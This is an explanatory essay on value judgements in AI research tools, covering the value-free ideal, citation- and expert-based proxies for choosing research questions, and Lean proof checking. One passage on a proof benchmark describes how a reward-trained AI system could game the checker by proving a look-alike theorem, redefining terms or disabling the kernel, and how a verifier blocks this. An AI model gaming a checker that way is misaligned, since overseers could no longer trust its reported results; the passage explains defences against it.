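# Value judgements and objective tasks in AI research tools

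## What it means to keep value judgements out of a research task

An AI research tool is an AI system that carries out part of an inquiry, such as searching the literature, proving a theorem, predicting how a molecule will behave, running an experiment or proposing a question to study. Many recent ones rest on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software, so it can look something up, run code, read the result and choose its next step. Developers train many of these systems by reward. A person or a program scores the system's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

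People often call the work of AI research tools objective, meaning that it has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A value judgement is a judgement that one thing is better, more important or more acceptable than another. Philosophers of science have long asked whether human scientists can do research without such judgements. The question becomes practical with machines, because whoever gives a machine a task has to state what it should do.

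### One request, five decisions

Suppose a water company finds an unfamiliar solvent in a river and asks an AI research tool to find out whether the compound is toxic. Someone has to make five choices before the tool can answer what looks like a plain question of fact.

The first step is choosing the problem. The company is asking about this compound rather than the many others in the river, and about its toxicity rather than which factory it came from or how to filter it out, mainly because people drink the water. The philosophers Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, give the example of a researcher who studies cancer to save lives. The wish to prevent deaths is about how the researcher wants the world to be.

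Someone has to state the research question exactly. The word "toxic" is not exact enough, since even table salt is toxic at a high enough dose. One exact version is whether a given concentration of a compound kills more than half of the fish in a tank within 96 hours. Another is whether drinking river water containing the compound for a lifetime would give cancer to more than one person in 100,000. A compound can easily pass the fish test and fail the cancer test. Choosing one version means deciding whose harm counts and which kind of harm counts.

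The tool must then choose how to assess the compound's toxicity. It might predict toxicity from the compound's structure, using the results of earlier tests on similar compounds, or it might order a test on cell cultures or live animals. These methods differ in accuracy, but also in cost, speed and the number of animals they kill. Elliott describes the same trade-off in regulatory science in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, where a method has to be accurate but also quick and standardised enough for regulators to use.

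After the test, someone must set a standard of acceptance, which is how strong the evidence must be before the tool answers "toxic" or "not toxic". Either answer can be wrong, and the two mistakes harm different people. Philosophers call the risk of making these mistakes inductive risk. The last step is deciding how to use the result. The company may install a filter, a regulator may ban the solvent, or both may do nothing. Elliott and Richards compare this step to the decision to build a nuclear power plant. Scientists can estimate how likely the plant is to malfunction, but whether to accept that risk is a separate question.

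If the company types only its one short sentence, the developers' defaults or the most common reading of "toxic" in the tool's training data will determine whatever the company left open. The user may never learn that there were choices to make.

A specification states a task exactly enough that a person or program can tell whether an output fulfils it. The fish question is close to being a specification once it names the species and the concentration, but the company's request is not. The checker is the person, program or rule that decides whether an output meets the specification. For the fish question, it could be a technician who runs the test, counts the dead fish and compares the count with the tool's answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. It might consist of a thousand compounds with known test results, scored by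 the share that a tool classifies correctly. If 950 of them are harmless, a tool that labels every compound harmless will score 95 per cent, so whoever writes the scoring rule still has to consider how heavily to penalise a missed poison.

Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, observe that efforts to automate research have mostly kept to tasks with clearly specified objectives. They list four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor inputs, heavy computation, demanding hardware and subjective goals. Subjective goals are an obstacle because a machine needs a well-defined objective, and some scientific goals are hard to turn into one. Their example is the choice between two scientific models, which can come down to personal preference.

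### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

Often the evidence does not settle which of two models is right, or has not yet done so. Suppose that rats given 100 milligrams of the solvent a day develop tumours at a rate 10 percentage points above that of untreated rats, and that at 200 milligrams the difference is 20 points. A straight line through zero fits both results and predicts one extra tumour per thousand rats at 1 milligram. A curve that stays flat up to 20 milligrams and then rises can fit them just as well, but it predicts no extra tumours at 1 milligram. Detecting that difference directly would take many thousands of rats. This situation, in which the evidence fits more than one hypothesis, is called underdetermination. Here the hypotheses give different predictions for the low doses that people downstream would drink.

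Scientists in this position appeal to other qualities of a hypothesis. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn named accuracy, simplicity, consistency (both internal and with other accepted theories), breadth of scope, and fruitfulness (the power to generate new findings). Most of these are usually regarded as epistemic values, which are qualities that people take as signs of truth or knowledge. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, economic or personal. A toxicologist might favour the straight line for an epistemic reason, such as its simplicity, or for a non-epistemic one, such as the expectation that it will lead to stricter rules and fewer deaths.

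The value-free ideal uses this distinction. In the philosopher Heather Douglas's wording, which most of the literature uses, judgements about whether to accept a scientific result should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". Despite its name, the ideal applies only to the part of research where scientists assess hypotheses, and it permits epistemic values even there. As Elliott stresses, it is a view about how scientists ought to reason, so examples of scientists who fall short do not refute it.

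Under this ideal, the water company may ask about the solvent because people drink the water, the laboratory may refuse to run a cruel experiment, and the regulator may ban the solvent on whatever grounds it thinks right. But neither the cost of a ban nor the fear of poisoned children should affect the judgement of whether the evidence shows the solvent to be toxic.

Philosophers disagree about whether the value-free ideal covers the exact statement of a question and the choice of method. Elliott collects the rival versions in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga apply the ideal only to inference from evidence to conclusion, so it does not cover the meaning of a word like "toxic". Dan Hicks, an opponent of the ideal, describes it as also covering the gathering of evidence, which would include the choice between fish and cell cultures. The physicist Percy Bridgman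 and the chemist Michael Polanyi may have wanted an even stricter version, in which the choice of basic research projects rests on scientific promise alone. Elliott, himself a critic, reports that most philosophers who work on the subject now reject the ideal as Douglas stated it. Menon and Stegenga are among those who still defend a form of it, as worth striving for even though no scientist fully attains it.

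### Can the two kinds be told apart?

All of this assumes that we can separate epistemic values from non-epistemic ones. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, calls doubt about this the boundary challenge. The philosopher Helen Longino is its best-known source.

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino compares Kuhn's list with one she draws from feminist writing about the sciences. Both include agreement with observation, but her list has novelty instead of consistency with accepted theories, and ontological heterogeneity instead of simplicity. Ontological heterogeneity is her term for a readiness to treat different kinds of thing as equally real and basic. Her list also includes a preference for explanations in which causes act on one another, and two practical aims: meeting human needs and distributing power more widely. She argues that the apparent contrast between a purely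 scientific list and a political one is misleading.

Longino's clearest case comes from economics. Standard models treat a household as a single actor whose interests are those of its head. This keeps the models simple because they contain only one kind of actor. A rival model gives the members separate and sometimes conflicting interests, which adds complexity but shows who does the unpaid work and who decides. Suppose both models fit the data equally well. Simplicity then counts against the rival only if simpler theories are more likely to be true, and this depends on whether the world is itself simple. An economist who picks the simpler model without grounds for believing that the world is simple has made a choice with political effects and no support from evidence. Consistency with accepted theories has a similar weakness, because it is a good guide to truth only where those theories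 are true. In an earlier paper, *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues* (1995), she drew the strong conclusion that in some theoretical contexts, the only reasons for preferring a virtue from either list are social and political.

The main reply comes from Daniel Steel's *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk*, which defines an epistemic value as one that promotes the attainment of truths. Some values do this intrinsically, such as freedom from contradiction, since a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true. Others do it extrinsically, by helping inquirers reach the truth without being signs of it, as ease of testing might. On this definition, a quality can be epistemic in one setting and not in another. Longino's household example therefore shows that simplicity is not always an epistemic value, but it does not undermine the distinction between epistemic and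 non-epistemic values. Steel thinks this distinction strengthens one of the main arguments against the value-free ideal.

Elliott grants that Steel has drawn a clear line in principle but doubts that it helps in practice. A scientist who does not yet know which hypothesis is true often cannot know whether simplicity promotes truth in that case. A developer writing a scoring rule that rewards a tool for simple hypotheses has the same problem, because they have to write the rule before knowing which hypotheses are true.

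### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling a research task value-free can mean any of three things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

Research tasks involve values, since caring about accuracy is already valuing something. Hardly anyone who has thought about it claims that a task can involve no values at all, and the value-free ideal does not require this. A concern for truth is also not enough to select a task. Longino points out in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that research communities look for particular kinds of truths, and that their questions and purposes determine which kinds.

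A more modest claim is that the task involves no values once the question is fixed. How plausible this is depends on how much the question specifies. "Is this compound toxic?" leaves nearly everything open. If the question also specifies the species, the dose, the 96 hours, the count and the number of repeat tests, the remaining work is close to mechanical. But the person who wrote the specification has already made the choices, so the claim is true of the tool's part of the work but not of the work as a whole. For some questions, such as what improves wellbeing, even a detailed specification doesn't remove the value judgement, because defining "wellbeing" requires one.

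The remaining claim is that the task involves only epistemic values. This is the value-free ideal applied to a machine, and the tool can meet it while making many judgement calls, such as whether to trust an outlying result or how much accuracy to give up for a hypothesis of wider scope. Elliott and Richards imagine climate scientists who recommend different models, some because a model is simple and consistent with earlier ones, others because a rival represents the physical system better. All of them may believe they are appealing only to epistemic values. Two AI research tools could differ in their recommendations in the same way.

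The philosopher Zina Ward, whose analysis Elliott and Richards summarise, separates four ways in which values can bear on a scientific choice: they can motivate it, justify it, cause it or be affected by it. The distinction matters more for machines than it did for people, because a toxicity predictor may have no motives and still apply a cut-off that only a moral argument could justify. That cut-off may also determine whether a factory closes.

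### Why people want the separation

The older reason for keeping value judgements out is trust. Longino rejects the ideal but fairly describes its appeal. People want scientists to accept theories impartially, without wishful thinking and without favouring one social group over another. They also want results to be universal, so that what counts as well supported in one community does so in every other, however different their values. Elliott and Richards note that several present-day defenders of the ideal likewise argue that science should remain a source all members of a society can rely on. The owner of the solvent factory and the anglers downstream can both accept a count of dead fish, even though they disagree about a great deal else. The argument also applies with some force to AI research tools, since one tool may answer the same request for very many people who share no moral outlook.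 Longino herself thinks a research community whose members hold different values and criticise one another's assumptions serves impartiality better than the ideal does.

The other reason, safety, applies to AI in particular. If a task needs no view of what is good, developers do not have to teach the tool one. Teaching one is hard because they would have to choose whose view to teach, and training by reward might instil something slightly different from what they intended. A system that prefers some states of the world to others may also act to bring about the ones it prefers. This worry lies behind proposals such as the "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without having goals.

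When value judgements are kept out of a research task for the sake of trust, the result must not depend on whose values went into it, whereas for safety it is enough that the tool itself holds none. For example, a committee might set the cancer threshold at one in 100,000 after a moral argument and have a program apply that number. The program needs no moral views of its own, but a factory owner who would have set the threshold at one in 10,000 has as much reason as before to contest the result.

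## Choosing which problems matter

The water company's first decision was to ask about the solvent. Even the usual form of the value-free ideal allows moral and political values to guide that choice. The choice becomes a technical matter when developers build an AI research tool that proposes questions, because they have to specify what makes one question better than another. Proposing questions is an agenda-setting task, meaning one of choosing what to investigate rather than carrying out an investigation someone has already chosen.

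An old argument implies that nobody can write such a specification without making a value judgement. It holds that there are more answerable questions than anyone can pursue, that ranking them requires a purpose, and that facts alone do not settle which purpose to have.

### Why facts do not rank questions

Simple counting supports the first premise. If the river contains 300 compounds and the company could test each on 20 species at 10 concentrations, there are 60,000 possible tests. Compounds can also act together, and 300 compounds form 44,850 pairs. Automation makes each test cheaper, but the number of possible tests grows much faster than anyone's capacity to run them.

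The sociologist Max Weber argued in his 1904 essay on objectivity that scholars in history and the social sciences have to select what they study, because any part of reality contains endlessly many details. They select what bears on values that people hold, which Weber called value-relevance. This differs from approval, since a historian can think the Reformation worth studying without taking a side in it. Weber also held that once a scholar has posed a question, the answer should be valid for anyone, whatever their values. But choosing to study the Reformation rather than the weather in Wittenberg in 1517 is still a judgement of importance.

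A small example makes the other two premises easier to see. Suppose the company can afford to study only one of three compounds. A million people drink water containing the first, and if it is as harmful as toxicologists fear, two of them will get cancer from it in their lifetimes. The second reaches a village of 500 people and would give one of them cancer. Nobody drinks the third, but it breaks down through a reaction that no chemist can explain.

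People can agree on every number and still disagree about which compound to start with. Someone who wants to prevent as many cancers as possible will start with the first, while someone who thinks no individual should bear a high risk will start with the second, because a villager's risk is 1 in 500 and a city dweller's is 1 in 500,000. A chemist may well start with the third.

Once there is a purpose, facts matter a great deal to the ranking. If the village has a second well, the village's compound drops down the list. If the third compound's unexplained reaction is found to destroy the other two as well, the third compound moves up for everyone. But people who disagree about the purpose can't always agree on the order by taking more measurements.

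In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science aims at significant truths, and that their significance depends on human interests, which include curiosity as well as practical needs. He compares science to map-making. A street map and an underground map of the same city can both be objectively accurate, but what each should include depends on what its users want to do. For Kitcher, a good research agenda is the one people would reach in an ideal deliberation, after learning what research can offer and what others need from it.

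### Are some truths simply deeper?

Counting the grains of sand on a beach yields a truth, and so did Darwin's work on natural selection. Most people would say that natural selection matters more, mainly because it explains more rather than because of its practical uses. If how much a truth matters depends only on its explanatory power, a tool could rank questions by that power, and the ranking would rest on an epistemic value alone. Kitcher defended a view of this kind in *The Advancement of Science* (1993).

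The objection holds for some choices. A toxicologist might choose between testing one more compound and studying an enzyme that 200 known poisons disable. The enzyme study could explain 200 results and the test would explain at most one, so the toxicologist can prefer the enzyme study without appealing to anyone's welfare.

Explanations are hard to rank in any absolute sense when they answer different questions. Fish may be dying below a factory both because its solvent damages their gills and because its licence sets no limit on the solvent. A physiologist will want the first explanation and a regulator the second. Kitcher once held that explanatory importance is independent of human interests, but he came to think that what counts as a good explanation depends on what people want to know.

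Explanatory power also has to be weighed against other considerations, such as time. If the enzyme study takes ten years and the single test takes a week, someone has to decide whether the people who need the results should wait. In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber pointed out that science can't justify even the wish to explain from within, since physics and astronomy assume that the ultimate laws of the universe are worth knowing and cannot prove it. Steel's test for an epistemic value, whether it promotes truth, doesn't rank problems either, because the number of sand grains is also a truth.

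The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that choosing a problem always takes a value judgement but the value can be purely epistemic. This happens when everyone with a stake in the choice wants only the deeper explanation, which is more common in pure mathematics than in toxicology.

### Executing an inquiry and setting its agenda

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Khosrowi separates AI tools that carry out a given inquiry from those that help set the research agenda. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is the first kind. Biologists had decided long before that protein shapes were worth knowing, and they could already determine them slowly in the laboratory. Khosrowi observes that tools like this tend to succeed when people understand the problem well, have large and reliable datasets, and face too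 many possibilities to search by hand without a good idea of where to look.

An agenda-setting tool suggests questions, hypotheses or collaborations, or predicts which ones will do well. The boundary between these tools and others isn't sharp. Google's AI co-scientist uses several instances of a language model to generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Khosrowi describes a trial in which microbiologists at Imperial College London gave it a question about how genes move between bacteria that they had already answered in unpublished experiments. The top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. Although the microbiologists had chosen the question, the system's ranking suggested which answers to look at first.

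According to Khosrowi, whether machines should set the research agenda depends on what science is for. If science aims simply at truth, and machines can find new truths efficiently, then perhaps they should set it. If science aims at significant truth in Kitcher's sense, people have to stay heavily involved. Khosrowi leaves both options open, but the aim of truth alone is hard to specify for a tool. A tool that maximises the number of truths it produces could do so by printing endless sums such as 1 + 1 = 2. To rule this out, its developers have to specify which truths they want.

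### How a good question becomes a number

No dataset labels questions by their true importance, so developers train agenda-setting tools on a measurable proxy that they hope correlates with importance. A common proxy is the citation count, the number of later papers that refer to a paper.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the sum of the citations it can be expected to receive in every year after publication:

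I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) is the number in its second, and E is the expected value. They use "scientific taste" to mean the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact.

Scientific Judge is a language model trained to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and pick the more cited one. The 720,341 pairs came from a pool of 2.1 million papers. Each pair contained two papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. The best version of the model was right on 82.7 per cent of the main test pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. On papers published after the training data ended, it was right 83.1 per cent of the time.

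Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Scientific Thinker writes several ideas in response to one paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With eight ideas, one that wins five of its seven comparisons earns 5/7, or about 0.71. After this training, a panel of three other language models preferred the larger model's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5 per cent of the papers, but nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out.

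Training of this kind pushes a model towards ideas that resemble frequently cited papers. This is likely to favour busy topics, where more authors are available to cite a paper, and work that other researchers can take up quickly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years of neglect, and that their controls do not remove every bias in citation counts. Their method also leaves out a large part of agenda-setting. Because each training pair came from a single field, the judge never learned to compare the importance of a good paper on malaria with that of a good paper on graph theory. Governments have to make this sort of comparison when they divide a research budget.

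Citations can also be the target when a program assesses ideas that no one has published yet. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) built a network of scientific concepts from more than 21 million papers and trained a program to predict the impact of such ideas. In most of their experiments, given one idea that became highly cited and one that did not, the program had a better than 90 per cent chance of ranking the highly cited one higher.

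The same two researchers tried a different proxy, expert interest, with a system called SciMuse. For *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), they recruited 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. For each leader, the language model GPT-4 wrote 48 proposals for joint projects with an unnamed colleague, based on both researchers' recent papers. A third of the proposals also used a pair of concepts that a program predicted would attract many citations, a third used a random pair, and the rest used only the papers' titles. The group leaders rated each proposal from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting").

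They returned 4,451 ratings, averaging 2.40. The most common rating was 1, and 24.9 per cent of the ideas received a 4 or a 5. In a smaller blind comparison, ideas that doctoral students had written in ten minutes each did about as well as the AI-generated ones.

Group leaders gave ideas built on concepts with high predicted citations an average rating of 2.35, slightly below the 2.45 for ideas built on random concepts. That gap could be due to chance. But the group leaders also tended to give lower ratings to ideas involving heavily cited concepts, which the citation program rated more highly. A developer who trains a tool on citations would therefore sometimes steer scientists toward ideas that a tool trained on interest would steer them away from.

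Gu and Krenn then trained a small neural network to predict which ideas scientists would rate 4 or 5 for interest. Its top pick got one of those ratings 51 per cent of the time, about twice the rate of a random pick. Interest was thus measured first by a scientist's rating and then by a program's forecast of that rating.

Group leaders seem to have rated familiar subjects more highly. They were less interested in projects with colleagues whose work was far from their own, though Gu and Krenn can't tell whether the leaders disliked crossing disciplines or preferred their own area. The ratings also reflect who took part, since 104 of the 110 worked at natural-science institutes. Gu and Krenn treat interest only as a sign that an idea deserves more thought, and point out that an idea can be important but obvious, or interesting but impractical.

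Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, hope to turn interest, surprise and novelty into objectives that a computer can calculate and maximise. They admit that, even with more than 4,000 rated ideas, they "cannot yet explain what makes an idea or discovery interesting". A successful formula would state a value judgement exactly, but someone would still have to choose it over one that counts, say, lives saved. Krenn and Champion expect people to go on setting the main directions of research and dividing up its resources.

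### When a prediction steers research

Researchers who see a forecast that a topic will be highly cited may move into that topic and cite one another. The forecast would then be a performative prediction, one that changes the outcome it predicts. In Khosrowi's example, an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of cash, which leads customers to withdraw their money and causes the shortage. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. If a forecast shows many deaths from an epidemic, people may stay at home, and fewer die.

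Khosrowi uses a map of all possible discoveries to show what a recommender tool might do. One region contains the discoveries people can make without the tool, another contains those they can make with it, and the two overlap. A line across the map separates discoveries worth pursuing from the rest. The tool can speed up work in the overlap, which Khosrowi calls acceleration. It can lead researchers to worthwhile discoveries they would otherwise have missed (expansion) or to worthless ones (misdirection). It can also draw them away from projects they would otherwise have pursued, which is a loss if the projects were worthwhile (foreclosure) and a gain if they were not (prevention). Foreclosure might happen if everyone consulted the same tool and the range of topics narrowed.

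Four of these five effects are defined by which side of the line a discovery falls on. Khosrowi assumes for the sake of argument that people agree where the line is, but concedes that they rarely do.

Developers usually test a recommender on past research, for example by training it on papers up to 2020 and checking its predictions against what researchers had done by 2023. Those researchers never saw the predictions, so a high score shows that the tool has learned something about how research develops. Once researchers start using the tool, a high score is harder to interpret. If the tool recommends 100 topics and researchers take up 60 of them, it may have identified 60 promising topics, or researchers may have chosen them because the tool recommended them.

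A controlled experiment could help separate these explanations, and Khosrowi calls for experimental studies of such effects. After the tool chose 200 topics, its developers could publish a random 100 and keep the others secret. If researchers took up 60 of the published topics and 20 of the secret ones, the recommendations would account for roughly 40 of the 60. But this would not show whether those 40 projects were better than what the researchers would have done instead.

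Khosrowi also warns against inferring that researchers should study something because they probably will. Two concepts may be likely to appear together in a paper because the subject is well funded, or because two professors know each other. A tool that predicts such pairings accurately has to use these facts, even though they are weak evidence of the work's merit. Some developers instead look for discoveries that scientists would probably miss, as Sourati and Evans did in materials science and medicine. They still need a standard for judging which discoveries are worth pursuing, because scientists sometimes neglect a question for good reason.

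### What agreement among experts shows

Another approach is to ask experts which projects they would choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research, which aims to understand and prevent harm from AI systems. The benchmark, which the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, measures how often a language model picks the research proposal that an experienced safety researcher prefers.

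The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship. They had the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have motivated these proposals, then edited the list and added their own questions. The model wrote 135 new proposals for the resulting 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and each question was assigned to four of them. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

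To make the benchmark, the team looked for pairs of proposals in which a researcher considered one clearly better. They kept a pair only if the researcher had reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give about 50. After discussion, agreement was 68 per cent among preferences held with strong confidence, based on 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and filtering by confidence. Discussion was not enough by itself, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49 per cent afterwards, slightly lower than before.

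Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement further. For the finished benchmark, the team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time, based on scores drawn at random from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference was being checked. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rises to 83 per cent when counting only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

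The models made some of their errors by giving proposals too much credit for answering the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent. The gap between models and people may therefore come as much from how models weigh the criteria as from what they know.

The researchers' discussions show why experts disagree with each other. About a third of their disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or not knowing earlier work. Another 23 per cent came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. But 21 per cent came from differences in how they valued importance, novelty and tractability (how feasible a project is), or in how they combined the three.

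The weights given to importance and tractability can change which proposal ranks higher. For example, one proposal might score 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, while a rival scores 3 and 5. A researcher who gives importance 80 per cent of the weight will prefer the first, by 4.4 to 3.4. With equal weights, the rival wins by 4 to 3.5. More evidence might change the scores, but it won't determine which weights to use.

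Agreement well above chance is evidence that the researchers share a standard, because people who judged by unrelated standards would agree only about half the time. It does not prove that the standard is right, since reviewers can share a mistake about what is promising. In the 1990s, grant reviewers repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó's proposals to work on messenger RNA, which later became the basis of widely used covid vaccines. The ten researchers came from two AI safety organisations and may have picked up similar views about what is urgent. The filters also favour cases where the researcher found the answer clear, so the benchmark is less informative about the proposals that most divide experts.

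Tong and colleagues cite a philosophical tradition that offers a reply. David Hume thought that taste could have a standard, set by what qualified judges agree on. If good taste in research is only what these judges agree on, their shared judgement cannot be wrong. But someone still has to decide who is qualified. The judges in SciMuse and TASTE were all researchers, and those in the citation studies were people who had written papers. People affected by the research, such as those who drink from the river, might rank the questions differently.

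### Would a perfect AI know what to study?

A sufficiently capable AI might take all those people's values into account. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) discuss this objection to their view in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science, and propose a two-part test for delegating research to it. The first part, human understanding, permits delegation only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires people who are accountable for their judgements to decide which questions matter and what findings mean. An AI could propose a thousand questions about the river, but a named researcher would have to choose among them and give reasons. The researcher would need real authority to reject the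 AI's suggestions, and would work within priorities set by the public and its institutions.

The objection is that an AI with a perfect understanding of human values could choose better than the scientists and funders who choose now, often with little input from the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni grant the premise and welcome AI that gathers people's preferences and proposes agendas. But following Kitcher, they say that a community settles what is significant by deliberating about it, and that its decision gets its authority from this process. They deny that values are fixed facts to be discovered. They compare the community's deliberation to an election, where an AI's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote even if it were certain to be right.

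Performative prediction gives this reply some extra support. If an AI announced what a community would decide after a year of debate, the announcement would become part of the debate and might change the result.

The comparison with elections, however, fits current research poorly, because expert committees award many grants and most citizens never hear about them. Heidari and Mohseni answer that this is a reason to make deliberation more inclusive. But until that happens, the practical choice may be between a small committee with little democratic authority and an AI that draws on the preferences of millions of people.

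Deliberation also takes time. If a year of debate about the three compounds ends with the choice the AI had predicted, the villagers have drunk the water for another year, and someone has to weigh that harm against the value of deciding together. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices and keep full deliberation for the important ones. Deciding which choices are important enough requires another value judgement.

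Their reply is mainly about who has the right to choose. It leaves open the possibility that an AI makes excellent suggestions and people adopt nearly all of them, in which case their power to reject a suggestion may be mostly nominal. Heidari and Mohseni recognize this danger and ask for a named person who can explain the choice, because nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI had ranked first. But the researcher could get the explanation from the AI as well.

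As a possible compromise, people could state their values and the tool could look for questions that serve those values. Khosrowi sees four difficulties with this. People often find out what they value only as the research goes on. The tool's training may have built in other values that its users can't see. Researchers competing to publish and win grants have an incentive to skip the reflection. And most existing recommenders give users no way to enter their values. The water company could have a tool rank the three compounds by expected cancers and get an answer in seconds. The village's compound would come second, and the company might not ask whether that was fair until it saw the list.

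## Theorem proving: what a proof checker settles and what it leaves open

After someone chooses a question, the answer still has to be checked. Mathematical answers are the most likely to be checkable without value judgements, because a proof either follows from its assumptions or doesn't, and a program can check which. A toxicologist, by contrast, must decide how many fish have to die before a chemical counts as toxic.

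### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it step by step. All the cases below use Lean, a proof assistant with a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

To check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even, for example, someone must first write a formal statement of the theorem, which serves as the specification. A whole number is even if it is twice a whole number, so the statement is that for all whole numbers a, b, k and m, if a = 2k and b = 2m, then there is a whole number n such that a + b = 2n.

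A person or an AI system then writes a proof. Here, proposing n = k + m and citing the rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) is enough. Authors usually write short commands, such as one to simplify both sides, and Lean expands them into a complete proof. Each step of the complete proof applies a basic rule, an earlier theorem or an axiom (a statement that mathematicians assume without proof).

Lean's checker is a small program called the kernel. It confirms that each step of the proof applies a rule correctly and that the proof ends in exactly the statement to be proved. If the author had proposed n = k − m, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because no rule turns 2k + 2m into 2(k − m).

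The kernel uses only the statement, the proof and its fixed rules. A company that wants the theorem to be true and a rival that hopes it is false will get the same result, and each can rerun the check on its own computer. This satisfies the value-free ideal. No one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and even epistemic values such as simplicity play no part, since the kernel accepts any valid proof, however inelegant.

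Developers have to guard against cheating, because an AI system trained by reward may find ways to pass the check without a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the defences of a benchmark of unsolved problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. A system could prove an easier theorem that resembles the right one, redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel while Lean processes the proof. A program called Comparator blocks these tricks by requiring the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, and by running the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but says false acceptances should be exceedingly rare.

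A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because a correct argument can fail the check if its author cannot write it in Lean. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The written proof took 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

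### Does the statement match what its author meant?

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the idea a mathematician meant to express. Suppose someone wants to say that subtracting one from a number and adding it back changes nothing, and writes (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0 because the result must also be a natural number. So 0 − 1 is 0, and when n = 0 the left side is 1 while the right side is 0. The intended fact is true of ordinary subtraction, but the formal statement is false, and an AI system could get full credit for disproving it. Adding the condition that n is at least 1 makes the statement true.

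Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true, because there are no even primes greater than 2. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A holds and B fails. If nothing can satisfy A, the statement is true whatever B is, and a system can prove it without establishing anything about B. Few people would write this example by accident, but contradictory assumptions are harder to spot when they are twenty lines apart.

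Both examples are plain errors. The author didn't write what they meant and would agree as soon as someone pointed it out. Correcting these errors takes care and expertise but no judgement about what matters.

Errors can be common even in carefully prepared benchmarks. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

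For these problems, a model submits a final answer, often a whole number or a formula, instead of a Lean proof, and a program scores only that answer as right or wrong. If the answer on file is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. Most of the problems are private, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of them. A rival therefore can't repeat the check as it could with a published Lean proof.

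Sometimes a question has more than one fair formal statement. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching AI system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that a public library then held in Lean. The system settled nine statements from seven problems, and unambiguously solved four of those problems. It settled two of the three parts of another problem and only a variant of a sixth, and both problems remain open.

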